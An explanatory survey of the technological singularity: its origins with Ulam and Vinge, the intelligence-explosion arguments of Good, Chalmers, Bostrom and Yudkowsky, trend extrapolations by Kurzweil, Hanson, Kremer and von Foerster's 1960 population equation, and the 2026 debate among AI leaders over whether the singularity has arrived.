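# Technological singularity scenarios and the mechanisms that could amplify intelligence

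## What is meant by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a proposed future event in which intelligence or technology advances so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition. In most versions the cause is a mind more capable than any human one, usually a machine, and in many, such machines then build better machines. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century. The term now covers several claims, about the pace of technical history, a sudden burst of machine capability and the limits of forecasting, and a person can accept one and reject the rest. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies announced that the singularity had begun or was close, but they did not agree on what it was.

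### Origin of the term

The word "singularity" first appeared in this sense in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a founder of game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. He described the idea in one sentence, without giving a mechanism or a date for the conversation, and did not say which of them had chosen the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam's sentence is too brief to show whether the two mathematicians meant anything so exact.

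Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, developed von Neumann's remark into a thesis. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay first presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that the change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and wrote that without it people would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

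He defended the expected speed with an analogy. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can model the world in their heads and try out actions there, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind that ran such trials even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. It could also design more intelligent successors, an argument the statistician I. J. Good had made in 1965. The analogy makes a change of pace plausible, but it provides no estimate of the size of that change and leaves aside problems that can only be solved through slow experiments in the physical world.

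Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might together act as one superhuman entity. A person and a computer might become so closely connected that the pair counts as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The last three are forms of intelligence amplification, which means increasing the abilities of human minds instead of building a separate machine mind.

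Computers, networks and interfaces all depend on hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge concluded from that trend that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described a future without a singularity, in which hardware progress would level off early in the new century because nobody could automate the design work that further progress required. The world would have very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up". In a later talk, Vinge (2005) offered a half-joking law to explain such a failure: the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each doubling of the hardware would then add the same amount to what software can do, so decades of doubling would produce only slow, steady improvement. He called the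 singularity "not at all a sure thing", but still thought it the most likely future, barring a catastrophe.

Vinge's 1993 essay also distinguishes a faster mind from a better one. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs at higher speed. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in the quality of thought. To illustrate it, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of life in a greatly sped-up dog's mind would add up to any human insight. Many speculations about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, seemed to him to describe only the weak kind. The dog example may be misleading, however, because humans write down what they learn and build on it. A thousand years of human thought has led to ideas that no one at the start could have followed, so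 speed alone might carry a human-like mind much further than a dog's.

### Terms from computing and mathematics

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out. An AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers that are set by training rather than written by hand. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples or tasks, measures how far the results fall short, adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have given a better result, and repeats. Compute is the processing work available for training models, running them or testing research ideas. A developer who wants a better model can use more compute or look for a training algorithm that gets better results from the same amount.

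In a feedback loop, the result of a process becomes one of its inputs, as when a bank adds interest to a deposit and then pays interest on the larger sum. AI development contains such a loop when a company uses a model to write and test the software that trains the next one. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes loops that run through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay because it requires only training a new model, while the production loop requires building new factories. These loops do not necessarily speed up, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a better model may only keep progress from slowing.

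Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every equal period. A quantity of 100 that doubles each year reaches 102,400 after ten years, while one that gains 100 each year, which is linear growth, reaches 1,100. The point where a graph of exponential growth seems to turn sharply upwards depends on the scale of the graph, so steady exponential growth does not mark out any date as a singularity. Defining a singularity as an event at a certain time requires something more, such as a threshold or a rise in the growth rate itself.

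### Three claims under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

Accelerating change is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so change now comes faster than it did five hundred years ago. People expect about as much change as they have already lived through, so they expect too little. The strong form holds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

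The prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky called the Event Horizon and credited to Vinge, is a limit on what people can know about the future. On this view, human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, so once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. In the strong form of the view, nobody can predict that future at all, because a person would have to be as intelligent as the new minds to know what they would do.

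The intelligence explosion is a rapid, escalating rise in machine capability caused by machines improving machines, although Yudkowsky's version also allows for people with enhanced brains. Intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence leads to further technology of the same kind. In the strong form, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, just as each fission in a nuclear chain reaction triggers more than one other. The process then reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

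Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, extending today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, means forecasting a period that is unpredictable under the strong prediction horizon claim. It also assumes that superhuman designers would work at the same pace as human ones.

The core claims are also independent, as three imagined worlds show. In one, Vinge's glut of riches, technology keeps growing exponentially for a century while human engineers do all the inventing. Change accelerates, but no mind ever surpasses theirs and no feedback loop of self-improving intelligence forms.

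The linear takeover described in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) illustrates a world with only a prediction horizon. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. If humans are at 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, the machines draw level after 45 years and then move ahead. If Vinge was right about superior minds, the horizon arrives even if the machines never work on AI. Sandberg explained that it might take people by surprise because they notice differences between minds near their own level much more readily than differences far below it, so steady progress could look like a long standstill followed by a leap.

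An intelligence explosion could occur even after the long historical acceleration of technology had ended, and the public could foresee its main result. For example, technical progress might have been slowing for fifty years when one laboratory's AI system started to improve its own design. Within months, the system could far surpass every human researcher while working only on a single known task set by its makers, such as curing a list of diseases. This explosion would itself be a case of accelerating change, but only in one system over a few months, whereas the school of accelerating change makes a claim about the general course of technology over centuries.

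These are only the main groups. Sandberg listed nine meanings, including a shift to a new form of organisation and the turning point at which growth starts to slow. Another, that progress becomes infinite in a finite time, has few if any defenders, but he found that the word "singularity" has led people to assume that every version involves such an infinity and to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. Vinge had already rejected that reading in a 2005 talk, explaining that he chose the word for a place where some regularity breaks down, with nothing necessarily going to infinity. In the same talk, he distinguished a soft takeoff, a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning.

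### What a lesser mind can foresee

Yudkowsky illustrated the strong prediction horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. An observer must play at Deep Blue's level to know where it will move. But a novice watching a champion play an average club player can predict the winner with near certainty, without being able to predict any of the moves.

That prediction rests on knowing that the champion is the better player and that she wants to win, an aim set by the rules of chess. Outside chess, an observer might know that a machine was far more capable than any person but have little idea of what it was trying to achieve. The observer could then expect it to succeed without being able to say at what. How much people can predict about events after a singularity thus depends on what they know about the new minds' aims as well as on how far those minds surpass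 them.

In a debate over Vinge's ideas, Finney (1998) suggested that people could draw some simple conclusions about minds far beyond their imagination, perhaps from general principles of selection and evolution, just as ants predict some of what humans do. Ants probably don't predict anything, so a better example is a dog that waits by the door at the hour of its walk.

Vinge himself did not consistently treat the world after the singularity as totally unpredictable. The 1993 essay predicts, for instance, that this world would still have many uses for minds of roughly human ability. It also urges people to set good initial conditions, which would be pointless if nobody could predict how those conditions would affect the outcome. By 2005 Vinge was claiming only that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", a claim of degree that is much easier to defend.

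A prediction horizon may not be an event at all, since its position depends on the observer and it recedes as she approaches. Vinge conceded much of this in a message that Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, passed on to a discussion list. He wrote that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept "singularity" as the stronger term because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, whereas the innate flexibility of the human mind had accommodated earlier technical horizons.

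His answer makes unpredictability less central to the definition. A medieval farmer could not have foreseen the electricity grid, yet no historian places a singularity in the farmer's century for that reason. If the coming change is special, it is because superior minds will arrive. Forecasts will fail as a result, more badly for some observers than for others. Researchers can at least try to test whether a superior mind exists, whereas unpredictability is a matter of degree and cannot by itself date a singularity.

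### The declarations of 2026

Leaders of AI companies nevertheless began to put dates on the singularity. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", and in July Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was "in the singularity". *AI singularity explained*, by the journalist Harsh Shivam, compares these remarks and finds that they use the same vocabulary for different positions, since Hassabis was describing a rehearsal and Altman the singularity itself. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that the world was evidently in "the early stages of the singularity".

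In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in the summer that, as far as he knew, none of the company heads had defined "singularity". He tried several definitions and judged the claim that it had arrived false under each, because people could still switch the systems off, had not merged with machines, and had not lost all ability to predict the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure that anyone would notice the transition. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller passes the point of no return while everything still looks the same.

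On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is far more than any human could read, so mathematicians have to rely on the checking programs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community ran several independent checkers and certified the proof within about a day. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line".

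On 22 November Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI developer, replied to a post about the hypothesis with "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He named no model and gave no specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that the world still had no "level-5" self-driving cars, which can drive without human help in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while developers have billions of hours of training data, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without being taught.

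This disagreement is partly about facts, but more about what "superintelligence" means. On the facts, NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes readers who objected that driverless cars already carry paying customers, and that a 17-year-old comes to the first driving lesson with 17 years of learning. The second objection is fair, though 17 years is still little compared with billions of hours of recorded data. If superintelligence means outdoing humans in virtually every domain, a single proof cannot establish it, however deep the theorem, and LeCun's examples of cars and robots are direct evidence against it. If it only requires surpassing the best human experts at some very hard intellectual work, the proof is strong evidence for it and the cars are irrelevant.

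Neither man said what would make it a singularity. Musk cannot have been using the proof as his test, because he had already posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, four months before Alpöge's announcement. LeCun's examples count against superintelligence in the broad sense but have little bearing on the intelligence explosion. That loop requires skill at AI research, and a system could have a great deal of it and still be unable to drive a car.

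## Reading a singularity off historical trends

Some forecasters have tried to predict when the singularity will happen by fitting a curve to measurements of past growth and extending it, without explaining in detail how machines would surpass people. Their predictions depend heavily on the choice of curve, because an exponential, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date and a curve that levels off can all fit the same data for a long time.

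### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil proposed the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and expanded on it in a 2001 essay. The law covers processes in which the products of one stage become tools for the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. Kurzweil argued that the capability of such a process grows exponentially, and that the percentage rate of growth also rises, because people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He estimated that progress in the twenty-first century would equal roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

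A technology usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Kurzweil held that the slowdown pushes engineers to find a replacement, which begins its own S-curve from a higher starting point. A long enough chain of S-curves then looks like one exponential, so the law does not require any single technology to improve for ever.

His main evidence is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 can buy, which he plotted for machines from the whole of the twentieth century. The number kept rising through five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. It doubled every three years before 1950, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by the end of the century. Later hardware improved more slowly. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), of the research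 group Epoch AI, examined 470 graphics processors, the type of chip that trains most AI models, and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Over twenty years, that rate gives a 256-fold gain, compared with roughly a millionfold gain from doubling every year.

Kurzweil expects a machine to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. He bases the second date on a calculation in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that 10^16 calculations per second would match one human brain, so ten billion brains come to 10^26. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, the machines built in one year would perform 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the total for humanity.

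The 2045 date depends on Kurzweil's choice of a billion, a very large round number, as the threshold, not on any change in the curve that year. If he had required machines only to equal humanity's total, his projection would have put the singularity about two decades earlier. The calculation also assumes that programmers will know how to turn raw computing power into intelligence. Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he describes 2045 as the time by which people will have merged with machines.

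### Objections to the milestones and the curves

Kurzweil also used lists of milestones, such as the first mammals, language, farming, printing and the personal computer. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next event, using logarithmic scales on which each step multiplies the value by ten. The points fell close to a straight line, with the time between events shrinking towards the present.

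Critics answered that people choose such milestones in hindsight. The biologist PZ Myers thought many of the early evolutionary events were arbitrary choices. A list may give the whole spread of farming one entry but count the telephone, the computer and the personal computer separately, because they are more familiar to its compiler. Kurzweil replied with fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found much the same line in all of them. This shows that he did not rig the selection, but the lists still share a bias because their compilers were also looking back from the late twentieth century.

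The type of graph makes matters worse. If someone picks events from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. These gaps form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, but the acceleration comes from the choice of dates. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in 2006 that the graph always places the singularity at about the time it is drawn, because it measures time back from the present. Someone who plotted Victorian milestones during Victoria's reign could have concluded that the singularity was due then.

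Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster whose list of milestones Kurzweil had used, made a different objection in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that natural growth processes follow S-curves and that the early part of an S-curve is easy to mistake for an exponential. An exponential matched to the start of a logistic, the standard S-curve, is only 11% too high when growth has reached a tenth of its ceiling, but it is double the logistic's value at the halfway point. Modis fitted a logistic to the milestones and concluded that the rate of change had peaked around 1990.

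Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that another then takes over. He also accepts that physics sets a final limit to computation, but thinks it lies far beyond anything his forecast needs. The history of computing supports him, since engineers have moved from one technology to a successor four times, but this does not guarantee a fifth transition. Modis's fit has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, since it depends on the same milestones.

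### The population equation of 1960

A forecast of world population offers a cleaner test, because its exact formula was published and its date has now passed. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American researcher in cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science* in November 1960.

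Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his students argued that humans differ because they communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster. If the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population N, then dN/dt = cN², where c is a constant, and the solution is a hyperbola, N = C/(T − t), which reaches infinity in the year T. The three authors let the data determine the exact power. They fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and obtained:

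N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. A doubling that starts in AD 27 takes about a thousand years, one that starts in 1927 takes fifty, and one that starts in late 2024 takes one year.

The typical deviation from the 24 estimates was about 7%. The predicted date had a margin of five and a half years either way, so naming an exact Friday was partly a joke; Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Demographers criticised the forecast. In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). The forecast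 still did well for three decades.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

The economist Javier Birchenall told readers of *Science* in October 2026 that the hyperbola consistently beat conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s, which were too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says population fell behind the hyperbola around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, puts population still ahead of it in 1994. The disagreement is trivial because the equation was within about 1% of the real total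 in those years.

World population growth had begun to slow much earlier, after peaking at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The equation's growth rate for any year is 99% divided by the number of years left, which gives only about 1.5% for 1963, so real growth was faster than the equation's when it began to slow. By the mid-1970s the two rates were about equal. After that the real rate fell while the equation's rose, but population was by then so far above the curve that it took almost twenty more years to drop below it. A forecaster who checked only the total would have thought the equation still worked long after its central assumption had failed.

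On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.33 billion people. This figure extends the United Nations projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which gives 8.30 billion for 1 July and growth of 0.83% a year. Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) reports a slightly lower US Census Bureau projection of 8.2 billion for July.

### Why the curve failed

Von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). Population growth stopped accelerating because families had fewer children, not because of famine or overcrowding. Births fell as contraception spread, women gained education and paid work, and people moved to cities. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his students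 had called for a cut of about that size, but they thought it would require a deliberate system of population control.

The equation was certain to fail before its final date. Demographers pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, and the equation would have broken that limit about a year and a half before the end. A growth equation that reaches infinity on some date must stop working before that date, but the infinity does not show when this will happen or whether growth will first reach some extraordinary level. In this case, growth departed from the curve at a fairly ordinary level.

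The choice of period mattered too. Birchenall noted that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated from the growth of the Neolithic, when farming began, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko reanalysed estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population grew exponentially but slowly at first, then gradually sped up, and followed a hyperbola only from about 1700, with the curve reaching infinity in 2030. The hyperbolic trend that seemed to span two thousand years may have held for only the last few centuries before population stopped following it.

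Population growth really did speed up, and the equation correctly predicted three more decades of acceleration. It failed because one link in the loop broke when a larger and richer population no longer meant a faster-growing one. Other loops of this type need not fade at a similar point. Determining whether they have such a weak link requires studying how they work, not just fitting a curve to past growth.

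### Kremer's model of population and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an economic mechanism for the hyperbola in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, regardless of population size. Any number of people can use an invention at once, unlike a field. Doubling the population therefore doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves. If A is the level of technology, N the population and g a constant, then (1/A) dA/dt = gN.

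Kremer assumed that for most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer. Suppose output is A × N^α, with α below 1 because each additional worker adds less output when land is fixed. If income per person stays at subsistence level, population rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). When technology grows at rate gN, population therefore grows at rate gN/(1−α), which is proportional to population, as in the 1960 equation. Kremer compared population with its growth rate from a million years BCE to 1990 and found that the two rose together until the 1960s.

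He also found a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off several populations from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time European sailors reconnected them around 1500. As expected, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the people had died out. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a smooth curve, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

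Kremer's fuller model allows for the break in the trend that the 1960 equation missed. In this model, population growth rises with income among the poor and falls with income among the rich. Once technology advances faster than population can grow, incomes rise, families shrink and population growth stops accelerating without any disaster. In an episode of the SSC Podcast (2019), the essayist Scott Alexander traced the end of the feedback loop between population and technology to the same cause. He suggested that AI could restart the loop, because wealth that no longer leads to more children could pay for more machine researchers.

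### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson instead described the same two million years of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. In his fit, the economy doubles every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The world economy has not yet doubled in as little as 6.3 years, because the fit treats today's economy as still a mixture of farming and industry.

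Farming thus sped up growth by a factor of about 246, and industry by about 144. Hanson noted that each mode had increased world output a few hundredfold before the next took hold, and that on this pattern another mode might appear within a century. If it brought a similar jump, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Such growth would transform the world within months, but output would never become infinite. The result is sensitive to the doubling time assumed for industry. With the 15 years that Hanson used in later work, industry's factor drops to about 60, and the next doubling time lies between three weeks and three months.

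It is hard to tell from the historical data whether growth came in separate modes or through Kremer's single accelerating process. Hanson's output figures for prehistory came from the economist J. Bradford DeLong, who had derived them largely from Kremer's population estimates, so the two models do not have independent support. Yakovenko's early exponential looks like a growth mode, but the gradual acceleration that follows looks more like Kremer's process. Even the date of a transition can depend on a model. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) puts the start of the Industrial Revolution at about 1700, assuming that humanity had to pass through six hard steps.

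Three modes also provide only two transitions to extrapolate from. If the factors by which doubling times shrink follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95% prediction range for the next doubling time runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years. At the upper end, the economy would grow more slowly than in Hanson's industrial mode. Hanson suggested a possible third transition, from the growth of animal brains, whose largest size doubled roughly every thirty million years, to the growth of the foraging economy. Including it narrows the range to between a few days and a couple of months. Nearly all the precision therefore depends on whether brain size and economic output belong in one series, which can't be determined from the doubling times.

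Even the narrow range depends on another growth mode occurring, and Hanson wrote that his results only weakly suggest one. The curve also does not show what would cause it, so he used a separate economic argument about emulated human brains, software copies that could do people's work.

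## The argument that machines will design smarter machines

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave a three-sentence argument for how such a jump could happen. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

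### What Good left unstated

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. The definition doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. Good thought that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both.

Once the machine exists, the first round of improvement follows. People designed the machine, so a better designer than people can design something better. For later rounds, each new machine must be a better designer than the one before, the gains must not dwindle, and each round must be fairly quick, or progress will be slow. Good also moved from what the machine could do to what would happen, which assumes that the machine or its owners will want a successor and can get the hardware, energy and time to make one.

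He attached a condition that later writers often drop. In his last sentence, he wrote that people need not invent anything more if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, quotes the sentence in full. The condition affects whether people would benefit from an intelligence explosion, not whether one would happen.

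### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in many of the missing steps. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" was his name for superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, and each holds only if no "defeater" gets in the way:

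1. Someone will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. The world will therefore have AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a legal ban and a simple lack of interest. A lack of the ability itself does not count as a defeater, because it would make one of the premises false. If it did count, the conclusion would be little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

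Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation that behaved like a person would count as AI. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. He measured intelligence purely by behaviour, which sets aside the objection that a machine might act intelligently without understanding or feeling anything. He wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

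His case for the second premise relies on an extendible method, his term for one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level minds but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning does look extendible, because developers can improve the training algorithm or train for longer. Developers now make AI models this way, so the premise looks more likely to be true than it did in 2010. It could still be false if machine learning stopped producing improvements near the human level, perhaps because models learn so much from human writing.

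The third premise contains Good's explosion. The first AI+ exceeds its creator by some margin, so it can create a system that exceeds itself by a similar margin, and so on up to superintelligence. This depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers also considered gains that halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. In that case, intelligence never rises more than 22% above its starting point.

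The thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Chalmers thought it was the most promising place to attack his argument. He later replied to 26 commentaries on the paper, and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated the same issue as a question of return on investment. If a unit of improvement leads to less than one further unit, the process dies out, and a million artificial geniuses achieve little more than one. If it leads to slightly more than one, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. If it leads to much more than one, a single system could race ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky compared this with the first nuclear reactor, built in 1942. The physicist Enrico Fermi calculated beforehand that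 the 57th layer of uranium would make a chain reaction possible, because he understood how uranium atoms behave. Nobody had a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a mind.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom divided the problem into two quantities. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort that one more unit of intelligence requires. It follows that:

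rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Suppose a system's intelligence, I, is 1 when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as its human makers do. The makers continue to supply one unit of effort, and the system supplies I units. Bostrom also supposed that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I as the system improves, so dI/dt = c(1 + I)I, where c is a constant. If human effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, the combined effort first doubles it in 7.5 months. Intelligence passes a thousand times its starting value just before the end of month 18, when the solution to the equation becomes infinite.

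How the system grows depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. If it rises in proportion to I, growth eventually becomes linear, even though the system's contribution to its own design keeps rising.

Bostrom supported his assumption with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposed that hardware and software together had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that each further unit of capacity had become easier to add. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the effort was not constant, because the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also argued that capacity is not the same as intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors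 in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad found Bostrom's other reasons for low recalcitrance either modest or speculative. Bostrom suggested, for example, that an AI system could improve quickly by absorbing the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad answered that humanity already has that library and has made only limited progress with it. This reply is hasty, because no one person has read more than a small fraction of the library, and a mind that knew all of it might notice connections between fields that specialists miss. But he is right that Bostrom offered no evidence that such gains would continue through many rounds of improvement.

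Recalcitrance also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If intelligence doubles every 18 months under constant effort, recalcitrance falls on a linear scale but stays constant on a logarithmic one. Chalmers recognised a similar problem in his own argument, which can succeed on one scale and fail on a logarithmic version of it. A scale is useful here only if it shows how much a gain in intelligence helps in designing the next system.

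### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All these arguments depend on the idea that one system can be more intelligent than another. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ and AI++. Chalmers did define them in the paper, but by comparing levels of intelligence, after assuming that a suitable measure exists.

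Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, called that assumption the most common misconception about AI. He wrote that technical people tend to draw intelligence as a single line rising from a small animal to a genius, like loudness in decibels, which makes it easy to imagine the line continuing upwards. He named Bostrom's book as an example of such a drawing. Kelly held that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept.

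Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, went further in his 2017 essay and denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He argued that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed this use of the theorem, which he regarded as a trivial statement about random problems.

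Yudkowsky explained the flaw using coin tosses in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had co-founded. One prediction method always gives heads a probability of 73%. It works perfectly for a bent coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but badly for most others. Another method, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at 50% and gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so four heads in a row raise the figure to 5/6. After a couple of hundred tosses, Laplace's rule predicts the 73% coin about as well as the fixed method does, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still, because she can notice that HTTHTTHTT repeats every three tosses.

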